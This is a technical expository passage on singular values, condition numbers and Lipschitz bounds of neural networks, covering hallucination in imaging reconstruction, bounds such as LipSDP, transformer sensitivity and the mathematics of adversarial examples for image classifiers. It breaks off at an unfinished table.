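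To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a brain image with two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb. The figure lay in the null space of A, while the thumb substantially affected the measurements. When given measurements of the brain without either detail, the network added the figure but not the thumb. In a similar experiment on computed tomography, which builds an image from X-rays taken at many angles, a network inserted the letters "SIAM" into a clean image. The letters did affect the measurements, though only slightly, so the fault does not require a null space.

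Gottschling and colleagues planted these details on purpose, so their experiments demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs in hospitals. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, a system for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated scans. In two patients the artefacts looked like signs of disease in the temporal lobes, but other scans confirmed that there were no lesions. These figures do not separate artefacts caused by weak measurements from those with other causes.

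Iagaru and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear instruments with additive noise. They prove that a method whose output changes too little when noise is added will hallucinate small details. They also prove an upper limit on the size of the false details that a method can transfer if it returns only realistic images consistent with the measurements. The limit is the greatest distance between two possible signals that could have produced the same noisy measurement. If the two signals in the blur example are the only possible ones, this limit is 0 when the noise is below 0.005 and 1 when it is above.

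### When a weak response does no harm

Iagaru and colleagues point out that the ambiguity of a linear map's measurements depends on which signals can occur, but its condition number doesn't. Suppose we know that the two pixels in the blur example are always equally bright. Every possible change then lies along (1, 1), where the gain is 1. A method can average the two measurements and ignore their difference, which recovers every signal exactly without amplifying noise, although κ is still 100.

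A method can recover signals that have a large component along the weak direction, as long as the differences between possible signals show up in the measurements. If the right pixel is always dark, every signal has the form (a, 0), which lies at 45 degrees to the weak direction (1, −1). But two such signals differ only along (1, 0), where A has a gain of 0.707, so a method can recover a with a gain of about 1.41, the reciprocal of 0.707.

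Traditional reconstruction methods use this kind of knowledge, often by assuming that an image is sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are close to zero when it is written as a sum of simple patterns such as wavelets. Gottschling and colleagues note that these methods typically avoid the false details and instability described by their theorems, provided A satisfies the robust null space property. This property ensures that two approximately sparse images with nearly the same measurements are close to each other. Sparsity alone does not ensure this, because the signals (0.707, 0) and (0, 0.707) each have only one nonzero entry, but the blur matrix gives them nearly the same measurements.

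A network that learns from examples has no such explicit description of the possible signals, and its training set may not supply one. For any network that accurately reconstructs a finite training set, and a detail that has a small enough effect on the measurements, Gottschling and colleagues construct larger collections of images that contain the training set. In these collections, the network hallucinates a version of that detail on every image outside the training set. They also prove that, for the same collections, an algorithm exists that avoids this error by choosing a suitable network for each measurement. The proof does not show that real brain scans resemble any of these collections. Some of the studies that Gottschling and colleagues review found sparse methods vulnerable to worst-case noise in practice, while others found them robust.

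## Which of these bounds carry over to neural networks?

No single matrix determines how a neural network responds everywhere, but near each input x the Jacobian J(x), its matrix of first derivatives there, gives a good approximation. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

If f is smooth, halving δ cuts the error of this approximation to about a quarter. The gain of a small perturbation of x therefore lies between σ_min(J(x)) and σ_max(J(x)), up to an error that goes to zero as δ shrinks.

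Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. With one hidden layer and no added constants, such a network computes f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x), and its Jacobian is

J(x) = W₂DW₁

Here D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that receives a positive number and a 0 for each unit that receives a negative number. D changes only when a unit switches on or off. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that these switches divide the input space into regions, and that within each region the network is a linear map plus a constant. If x + δ is in the same region as x, the approximation above is exact.

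For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Its Jacobian is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so its only singular value is 1 in both regions.

### From local gains to the gain between two inputs

To compare two inputs x and y that are far apart, let v = y − x and add up the small output changes along the straight line between them:

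f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tv)v dt

Suppose σ_max(J) is at most L everywhere on the line segment from x to y = x + v. Then J(x + tv)v has length at most L‖v‖ for every t between 0 and 1, and so does its average over t. That average is the change in the network's output, so the gain between x and y is at most L. The argument also works for ReLU networks, because they are continuous and we can add up the changes in output between successive region boundaries.

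The upper bound therefore carries over if the domain is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with every pixel between 0 and 1 is convex. No constant smaller than the largest σ_max(J) is an upper bound, because very short steps in the worst direction have gains arbitrarily close to that largest value. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give convexity as the condition under which the largest local gain equals the Lipschitz constant.

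On a domain that isn't convex, the bound can fail badly. For example, let f be the angle in radians of a point outside the unit circle, with the plane cut along the negative horizontal axis. The local gain never exceeds 1. But the points (−1, 0.005) and (−1, −0.005), on either side of the cut, are 0.01 apart and their angles differ by about 6.27, a gain of about 627.

The lower bound doesn't carry over even on a convex domain. The vectors J(x + tv)v can all be long and still cancel out when they point in different directions. The map t ↦ (cos t, sin t) has the Jacobian (−sin t, cos t), which has length 1, so its singular value is 1 for every t. Yet t = 0 and t = 2π both give the output (1, 0), so the gain between them is zero. The bound fails in the same way for a network that computes |x|, since 1 and −1 have the same output.

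A nonlinear map can send different inputs to the same output even if its Jacobian has a low condition number everywhere. For example, the Jacobian of the map (s, t) ↦ (eˢcos t, eˢsin t) has two singular values, both equal to eˢ, so κ = 1 at every input, but increasing t by 2π leaves the output unchanged.

A weaker lower bound does hold near each input of a smooth function. If the Jacobian changes at a rate of at most M, then

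‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≥ σ_min(J(x))‖δ‖ − ½M‖δ‖²

For the circle, σ_min and M are both 1, so two values of t less than 2 apart must have different outputs.

### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

The largest σ_max(J) over all inputs is hard to find, but there is an easy upper bound on it. Each weight matrix W_k multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most σ_max(W_k), and ReLU never increases a distance. A network with L weight matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most

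σ_max(W₁) × σ_max(W₂) × … × σ_max(W_L)

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) traces this product bound to the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced the term "adversarial examples".

Other components need their own factors. Luo and colleagues calculate a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. For the sigmoid they calculate ¼, where earlier papers had used 1. Many deep networks contain residual blocks, which compute x + φ(x) from an input x. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block is 2. Fifty such blocks in a row have a bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

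The product can be far too high even for two matrices. Let W₁ = diag(1, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1), with no activation between them. Both have a largest singular value of 1, so the product bound is 1. But the combined map is

W₂W₁ = diag(0.1, 0.1)

and its gain is 0.1 in every direction. The first matrix preserves changes to the first input and the second matrix shrinks them, while the reverse happens to changes to the second input. The product bound assumes that a single change meets the strongest response of both layers.

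Condition numbers are misleading in the same way. W₁ and W₂ each have κ = 10, so the product of their condition numbers is 100, but the combined map has κ = 1. A network of badly conditioned layers can therefore be perfectly conditioned.

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, use a product of this kind to bound a network's condition number. They define the condition number at x by comparing proportional changes, as in the linear case. Where the Jacobian exists, it equals

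σ_max(J(x)) · ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Their bound on its largest value multiplies together the condition numbers of all the weight matrices and a factor for each activation. They list several activations with finite factors, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Plain ReLU isn't on the list, and it has no finite factor because it can turn a nonzero vector into zero.

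Savostianova and colleagues define the condition number of a weight matrix in a way that ignores its null space. As with linear classifiers, inputs close to the null space can therefore violate the bound. A layer with the single row (1, 0) has a condition number of 1 under this definition, but at the input (0.01, 1) a 1% change can double its output. The product is a safe bound only if the weight matrices have no null space, or if something else keeps each layer's input away from the null space.

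### How ReLU destroys lower bounds

Without activations, the matrices' smallest gains can also be multiplied, which gives a lower bound on the combined gain. In the diagonal example, σ_min is 0.1 for both matrices, so the combined gain is at least 0.01 in every direction. This bound is ten times lower than the actual smallest gain, but it is valid and above zero.

ReLU removes even this guarantee. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so that every weight matrix is orthogonal and has κ = 1. At x = (1, −1) the second hidden unit is off, and the Jacobian is

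J(x) = diag(1, 0)

Its smallest singular value is zero. Large input changes can also be lost, since (1, −1) and (1, −5) are 4 apart and both give the output (1, 0). The upper bound of 1 still holds.

Some ReLU layers lose no information. A layer that computes both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input has a gain of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, between any two inputs, but it needs twice as many hidden units. Leaky ReLU also keeps a lower bound above zero, because it multiplies any difference by at least its slope for negative inputs. But with a slope of 0.01 and ten activation layers, the activations guarantee a factor of only 10⁻²⁰. Architectures that guarantee a useful lower bound have to constrain the layers more tightly.

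### Counting the directions with no first-order effect

When a network has fewer outputs than inputs, no choice of activation can rescue the lower bound. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and classifiers for it commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. They return 1,000 scores. By the same count as for the linear digit classifier, the null space of the Jacobian has at least

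150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528

dimensions. At every input where the Jacobian exists, a small step in any of these directions leaves all the scores unchanged to first order. For a single score, Balasubramanian and colleagues put the number of such dimensions at one fewer than the number of inputs, because only movement along the gradient changes the score.

The null space of a network's Jacobian, unlike that of a linear model, may change with the input, so a direction that is flat at one image may not be flat at another. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider a straight path through n regions of a ReLU network with d inputs. The directions that are flat for one score in all n regions typically form a space of d − n dimensions. By the same reasoning, a network with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 scores has at least 150,528 − 1,000n common flat dimensions, which leaves 528 after 150 regions. This doesn't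 prove that long flat paths exist, because a path in one of these common directions may enter other regions.

A theorem from topology does establish that some large changes have no effect at all. Choose 1,001 perpendicular input directions and consider every perturbation of length r that combines them. These perturbations form a sphere, and the Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees that any continuous map from this sphere to 1,000 numbers has the same value at some pair of opposite points. So for any image x and any length r, there is a perturbation δ of length r with

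f(x + δ) = f(x − δ)

The inputs x + δ and x − δ are 2r apart and have identical scores, so the smallest gain between any two inputs is zero. The theorem doesn't specify what these inputs look like or whether a person would label them differently.

### Measuring the gain at one input

The Jacobian J of an ImageNet classifier has about 150 million entries, but power iteration can find its largest singular value, σ_max, without writing them out. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1. Standard machine-learning software can compute Jv and Jᵀu directly for any vectors v and u, using backpropagation for Jᵀu. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th right singular vector by σᵢ². The component along the first right singular vector, v₁, grows fastest, so v turns towards v₁ and ‖Jv‖ approaches σ_max.

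Scaman and Virmaux use a similar trick for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter all over an image and whose full matrices are awkward to construct. For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, they differentiate

g(x) = ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖²

Subtracting f(0) removes the constant b, and the gradient of ½‖Mx‖² is MᵀMx, exactly the product that power iteration needs.

The smallest singular value is harder to find. For an ImageNet classifier, σ_min is zero, so we want the smallest nonzero singular value. Power iteration strengthens the largest components and soon makes the small ones negligible. One alternative is to iterate with σ_max²I − JᵀJ, which has its largest eigenvalue where JᵀJ has its smallest, but this can be extremely slow. Boyd and Lall's four-by-four matrix has singular values 10, 7, 0.1 and 0.05. Starting from equal components, ordinary power iteration needs 7 rounds to make the component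 along v₁ a hundred times the one along v₂. Iterating with the shifted matrix needs about 61,000 rounds to separate v₄ from v₃ by the same factor. Inverse iteration needs far fewer rounds, but each one requires solving a system of linear equations.

With only 1,000 outputs, one can also run backpropagation once for each score and compute all the singular values from the thousand-by-thousand matrix JJᵀ. This is practical for a few images but takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. The eigenvalues of JJᵀ are the squares of the singular values, so in single-precision arithmetic, rounding errors can obscure any singular values several thousand times smaller than the largest.

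For any unit vector v, ‖Jv‖ lies between σ_min and σ_max, so a search over v that stops early underestimates σ_max and overestimates σ_min. Both errors make the network look better conditioned than it is.

### Bounding the gain everywhere

Measuring σ_max(J) at one input doesn't show whether it is larger elsewhere. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with its own Jacobian. Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, because any method for finding it could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is a known hard problem. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gradient-based search doesn't help much either, because σ_max(J) is constant within each region of inputs that share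 an on-off pattern, so its gradient there is zero.

For many purposes, we only need to know the largest gain near one image. Luo and colleagues describe two ways to estimate or bound it. CLEVER measures the size of the gradient at random points in a ball around the image, then fits a statistical distribution to the largest values to estimate the maximum. This estimate can be too low. Fast-Lip gives a guaranteed upper bound by identifying the ReLU units that stay on or stay off throughout the ball and allowing for both states in the rest.

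LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, improves the product bound over the whole input space by using more information about the activations. The network that computes |x| shows how. Let the input change by Δx, and let Δz₁ and Δz₂ be the resulting changes in its two hidden units. Because the slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, Δz₁ lies between 0 and Δx, and Δz₂ lies between 0 and −Δx. We can write this as

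Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) ≥ 0 and Δz₂(−Δx − Δz₂) ≥ 0

Expanding the brackets confirms that

(Δx)² − (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² = (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)² + 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) + 2Δz₂(−Δx − Δz₂)

No term on the right can be negative, so the output change Δz₁ + Δz₂ is never larger than Δx. This proves an exact Lipschitz bound of 1. The product bound is looser, at √2 × √2 = 2, because it uses only the fact that ReLU never increases a distance.

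The proof depends on multiplying each inequality by a suitable number, here 2. For a larger network, LipSDP chooses one multiplier per hidden unit to get the lowest Lipschitz bound that follows from the multiplied inequalities. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe LipSDP's bounds as the tightest available in polynomial time but report that the method scales badly to deep and wide networks.

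Syed and Hu show that choosing suitable multipliers with a formula gives a valid bound without the optimisation. One choice gives the product bound. Another gives ECLipsE-Fast, a 2024 method that works through the layers in order and takes the earlier ones into account. They also derive several new formulas. On four small networks trained on handwritten digits, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.8 and 19.9, and the best new formula lowered them by 3% to 8%. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, the bound fell from 74.6 to 67.6. Syed and Hu report no lower bounds, so it is unclear how far the new bounds are above the true values.

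### How loose the bounds are

Measuring the slack requires an upper bound and a lower estimate for the same network. Scaman and Virmaux computed both for small ReLU networks. Their lower estimates are the largest values of σ_max(J) that a search over inputs found. They also tested SeqLip, which refines the product bound by accounting for how well neighbouring layers align.

| Network | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Largest gain found |
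|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 convolutional layers, MNIST | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 convolutional layers, MNIST | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |

The results for networks with two inputs are the most reliable, because a fine grid can cover a plane. For these networks, the product bound was about 5 times too high with four layers and over 1,000 times too high with ten. For the digit classifiers, Scaman and Virmaux had to use simulated annealing, a randomised search. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, this method found a gain of only 5.8, while the grid found 17.1, so its estimate of 108 is probably too low as well. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, the product bound would still be about 4,000 times the true constant.

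Misalignment between layers explains part of the gap, as in the diagonal example. The product bound is exact only if, at some input, the activation carries each layer's strongest output direction onto the next layer's strongest input direction. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that if these directions are random and one singular value dominates in each wide layer, every activation layer reduces the true constant by a factor of about π relative to the bound. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is π⁴, or nearly 100. Trained layers aren't random, and SeqLip improved on the product bound by a factor of only 5.4 for the ten-layer digit classifier.

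This much slack makes the bound useless as a guarantee. The difference between two scores has a gain of at most √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant. If an image has a margin of 10, the bound of 4.5 million guarantees its label only against perturbations shorter than about 0.0000016. Changing one pixel by one brightness level is a perturbation of length 0.004. If the true constant were 108, the guarantee would cover perturbations up to length 0.066.

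The product bound also depends on how a network is trained. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers of small colour photographs, both about 45% accurate. The one trained with limits on its singular values had a bound of 15.2, and the other had a bound of 7,618.8.

### Transformers

Standard transformers, the networks behind large language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant if their inputs can be arbitrarily large. The reason is self-attention, which replaces the vector for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights come from inner products between token vectors, so the matrix that acts on the inputs also depends on them.

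Two tokens with one number each, x₁ and x₂, are enough to demonstrate the problem. Suppose all the learned weights are 1. The output for the first token is px₁ + (1 − p)x₂, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−x₁(x₁ − x₂))). At x₁ = 0 the two tokens have equal weight, and the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is

½ + x₂²/4

If x₂ is 10, the gain is 25.5, and if x₂ is 100, it is about 2,500. A slight change to x₁ shifts the attention weights. When x₂ is larger, the weights shift more, and each shift changes the output more.

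The gain is finite if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. But the bound on the gain can still be large. For a single attention layer, Luo and colleagues quote a bound that grows with the square of the maximum input size and the square root of the number of tokens.

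*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) tightens such bounds by using the attention weights at the actual input. A small change in the inner products alters the average most when the weight is split evenly between two tokens, as in the example above, and hardly at all when nearly all the weight falls on one token. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the method gave smaller bounds than earlier formulas in every attention layer of a large vision transformer. The comparison covers single layers, and multiplying the bounds across layers could make the result loose again.

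Newhouse and colleagues calculated a bound for a whole language model with 145 million parameters, after modifying its attention and residual connections so that a finite bound existed. When they kept the bound below 10, the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

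They suspect that the model operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. This evidence is indirect because the size of activations on ordinary text doesn't measure how much the output changes between two inputs. Without a search for the inputs with the highest gain, there is no lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant to compare with 10²⁶⁴.

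## Do adversarial examples follow the directions a model amplifies most?

Adversarial examples for a regression model follow the direction the model amplifies most, by definition. If an attacker can add any perturbation of length up to ε to the input of a linear map and wants to move the output as far as possible, the best choice is εv₁ or −εv₁, where v₁ is the first right singular vector. This moves the output by σ_max ε. The same is true of very small perturbations in a neural network, with the Jacobian in place of the matrix. An attacker who wants to maximise the error of a prediction that is already wrong may prefer a different direction that adds to the existing error.

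A classifier's label depends only on the differences between its scores, so an attacker needs the direction that changes one of these differences fastest. This may not be the direction that changes the scores most overall.

### The smallest perturbation that changes a label

A linear classifier gives class i the score w_iᵀx + b_i, where w_i is the i-th row of its weight matrix. Suppose the model picks class i for an input x, with a lead of g over class j. A perturbation δ changes this lead by (w_i − w_j)ᵀδ, so class j overtakes class i when

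(w_j − w_i)ᵀδ > g

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖‖δ‖. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length at least

g / ‖w_i − w_j‖

to produce a tie. The perturbation −g(w_i − w_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖² has exactly this length and does produce one, and any longer step in the same direction puts class j ahead. Geometrically, the formula gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, the plane on which the two scores are equal.

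With more than two classes, the attacker computes this distance for every rival class and targets the closest, which isn't always the runner-up. If the runner-up, class j, is 1 point behind and ‖w_i − w_j‖ is 1, the distance is 1. A third class k that is 2 points behind is only 0.2 away if ‖w_i − w_k‖ is 10.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, and the best strategy is to change all of them by exactly ε, each in whichever direction helps class j. This reduces the lead by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w_i − w_j, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that produces a tie is therefore

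g / ‖w_i − w_j‖₁

For example, let w_i − w_j = (3, 4) and g = 5. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), of length 5/5 = 1. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes both inputs by −5/7, or about −0.71. For real images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the attack harder.

The ℓ2 formula also covers deep networks without activations, because their weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network*, call the rows of this matrix "probing vectors". They point out that an attacker only needs to change the part of x that lies in the plane of the two classes' probing vectors. If the network has no added constants, removing that part makes both scores zero, so the distance to a tie is at most the length of that part.

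### The least sensitive direction can decide the label

The matrix A = ½[[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]] maps an input to two class scores. Its gain is 1 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1), but only movement along (1, −1) can change the label. At x = (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 0.501 and 0.499. The smallest perturbation that produces a tie is (−0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.141 and lies in the direction of lowest gain.

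The largest singular value guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary. The difference w_i − w_j is Aᵀ applied to a vector of length √2, with one entry equal to 1, one equal to −1 and the rest 0. So ‖w_i − w_j‖ is at most √2 σ_max, and the distance to the boundary is at least g/(√2 σ_max). The table compares this guarantee with the actual distance at (0.6, 0.4) for four matrices. B is ½[[1.01, −0.99], [−0.99, 1.01]], which has the same singular values as A but has its highest gain along (1, −1).

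| Matrix | σ_max | κ | Lead | Guaranteed distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.141 |
| 100A | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0014 | 0.141 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

All four matrices give the first class whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, so they are equally robust, but this can't be inferred from σ_max or κ. The guarantee is exact for B, where the label depends on the input's component along the most sensitive direction. For A, the guarantee is 100 times too low.

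Standard attacks on classifiers automatically exclude the direction (1, 1). They usually work by increasing the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of correct probabilities. The entries of each vector add up to 1, so the entries of the gradient add up to zero. With two classes, the gradient is a multiple of (−1, 1), and multiplying it by Aᵀ gives an input gradient along (−1, 1) too. The attack on A therefore moves along the least sensitive direction from its first step.

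In a neural network, the gradients of the two scores replace w_i and w_j. The formula then gives only an estimate, which can be poor if the gradients change between the input and the boundary.

### Why random noise is mostly harmless

For a single score wᵀx with d inputs, the worst perturbation of length ε changes the score by ε‖w‖. A random perturbation of the same length produces a root-mean-square change of ε‖w‖/√d, so the worst case is √d times the typical one. This factor is 28 for an MNIST image and about 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 inputs. It also applies to the difference between two scores, which is itself a weighted sum of the inputs.

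Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, put a limit on how often noise changes a label. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from an image with n inputs. If the noise is spread evenly through a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Random noise ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation moves such an image across the decision boundary at most once in 10 million draws.

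To test this on trained networks, Sutton and colleagues divided three image collections into two-class problems and trained a convolutional network on each. They also tested two existing ImageNet classifiers with all 1,000 classes. They attacked each image by computing the gradient of the loss once and finding the shortest step in that direction that changed the label. On every image where the attack worked, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length. The noise columns give the percentage of these images that the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations. Figures for the first three collections are medians over the two-class problems.

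| Test images | Vulnerable to attack | Noise 2× | Noise 5× | Noise 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The networks withstood random noise much better than aimed perturbations, but not as well as the formula predicts. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest point on it, 2,000 random perturbations, each ten times as long as the aimed one, would succeed on at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images. They succeeded on 40.6%. Part of the gap may come from the attack, which follows a single gradient and can miss nearer points. A flat boundary about 40% closer than the point the attack found would produce errors at roughly this rate. Curved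 boundaries could also contribute.

Sutton and colleagues found that noise is a poor test of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Training on CIFAR-10 images with large amounts of added noise also hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

They also show that a classifier can be vulnerable without high gain. In their model, the inputs of two classes are spread evenly through two balls of radius 1, with centres at distance ε on either side of a flat boundary. The score is simply the distance from the boundary, so its gain is 1. Take ε = 0.05 and 10,000 dimensions. The balls overlap almost completely, but in so many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. Almost every input is therefore on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about 0.05. Their theorems imply that:

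- the classifier mislabels at most 2 inputs in a million;
- a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the label of nearly every input, although two random inputs are typically about 1.4 apart;
- random noise of length 0.5 causes an error at most 0.4% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that large Jacobians cause adversarial examples. Sutton and colleagues accept this as one possible cause, but in their model the cause is a small margin. The margin is also why random testing doesn't reveal the problem. In a variant with no gap between the classes, noise of a fixed length changes a substantial share of labels regardless of dimension.

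### The linear explanation and its critics

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, uses similar arithmetic in an early explanation of adversarial examples. If each of d inputs changes by ε in the most harmful direction, a score wᵀx changes by ε‖w‖₁, or εmd if the average absolute weight is m. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by about 8 for an MNIST image and about 1,500 for an ImageNet image. Many input changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the score. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are too nonlinear. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea by changing every pixel by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient.

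The calculation explains why aimed perturbations are more effective than random ones, but adding inputs makes a model more fragile only if its lead g doesn't grow enough to compensate. Suppose we split every pixel into four smaller ones with the same brightness, and give each the original pixel's weight. In a linear classifier without added constants, ‖w_i − w_j‖₁ and g both become four times as large, so the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the label stays the same size. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation doubles, but so does the ℓ2 length of the image.

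Gao and colleagues object that almost every classifier, including an optimal one, withstands random noise better than worst-case noise, so this gap can't explain why neural networks in particular are so fragile. They instead compare the worst-case robustness of networks with that of the best possible classifier, and note that researchers still disagree about the cause of this fragility. Competing explanations include highly curved decision boundaries, boundaries too close to the data, and patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to alter.

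### Relying on too few features

Gao and colleagues propose feature compression as the explanation. They argue that a network often uses only a small part of the information that distinguishes the classes, so an attacker has to change only that part. Their simplest example has d classes with one training image each, and every pixel is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two images are then about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest training image withstands every perturbation shorter than about √(d/2), which is about 20 for d = 784.

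Suppose instead that a linear network gives each training image a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The weight vector of a class must then be perpendicular to the other d − 1 images, which leaves only one possible direction. The score depends only on an image's component in that direction, which has a typical length of about 1, while the whole image has a length of about √d. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation can change the label without its length having to grow with d. In this example, the formula g/‖w_i − w_j‖ gives a root-mean-square distance of about 0.7 to the boundary with any other given class. With 784 pixels, this is 28 times smaller than the distance for the nearest-image classifier.

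The same network is also undersensitive. The image of class i is about 40 away from the image of class j. Moving from the first towards the second, but leaving out the component of that movement in the plane spanned by w_i and w_j, typically produces an image only about 2 away from the second. Yet its scores for both classes are exactly the same as at the start.

The nearest-image classifier is also linear and has the same inputs, but it is less fragile, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs explains the fitted network's fragility. It picks the training image x_i that maximises x_iᵀx − ½‖x_i‖², so x_i serves as the weight vector. If the columns of X are the training images, this classifier uses Xᵀ and the fitted network uses X⁻¹. The two matrices have the same right singular vectors but reciprocal gains, so the direction that one amplifies most is the direction that the other amplifies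 least. Their condition numbers are identical, although the classifiers' robustness differs by a factor of about √d.

The weakness in the example comes from requiring scores of exactly 1 and 0. An accurate classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score. Gao and colleagues say that the stricter condition makes the analysis easier and that their predictions match experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet classifiers. They also prove a similar result for two classes with 2^d points in total, again requiring the network to produce exact scores.

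In a nonlinear network, the scores of two classes near a given input can be changed by moving the input from the direction of one class to the direction of the other. Making only the part of that movement that lies in the plane of the two score gradients has the same effect on both scores to first order. If the gradients point in random directions, this part contains on average 2/d of the movement's squared length, where d is the number of input dimensions. For an ImageNet classifier, it would be about 274 times shorter than the full movement. This estimate depends on the assumption of random gradients. If the gradients pointed along the real differences between classes, the difference in length would be much smaller, or zero.

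### Attacks built from singular vectors

One way to test whether the most amplified directions change labels in trained networks is to compute those directions and use them as attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single faint pattern can cause a network to misclassify most natural images when added to them. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) constructed such patterns from Jacobians in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*.

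They chose one hidden layer of a network and stacked its Jacobians at 64 images into one tall matrix J. They then looked for the perturbation v that maximises ‖Jv‖_q under a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of v, where the ℓ_q norm is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the absolute entries. This generalises the first right singular vector, which is the solution when both norms are ℓ2. They used q = 10, so the largest changes in the layer contribute most to the norm. The full matrix could need about 30 terabytes, so they used a version of power iteration that never constructs it.

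Khrulkov and Oseledets added each pattern to 50,000 ImageNet images, changing pixels by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The best patterns changed it for 60% of the images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. A pattern constructed from only 16 images changed it for 56% on VGG-19. The patterns also transferred between networks. The one built for VGG-19 changed VGG-16's prediction for 60% of the images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did.

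A higher gain did not reliably produce a more effective attack. These are the results for four layers of VGG-19, from the earliest to the latest:

| Layer | Largest gain found | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
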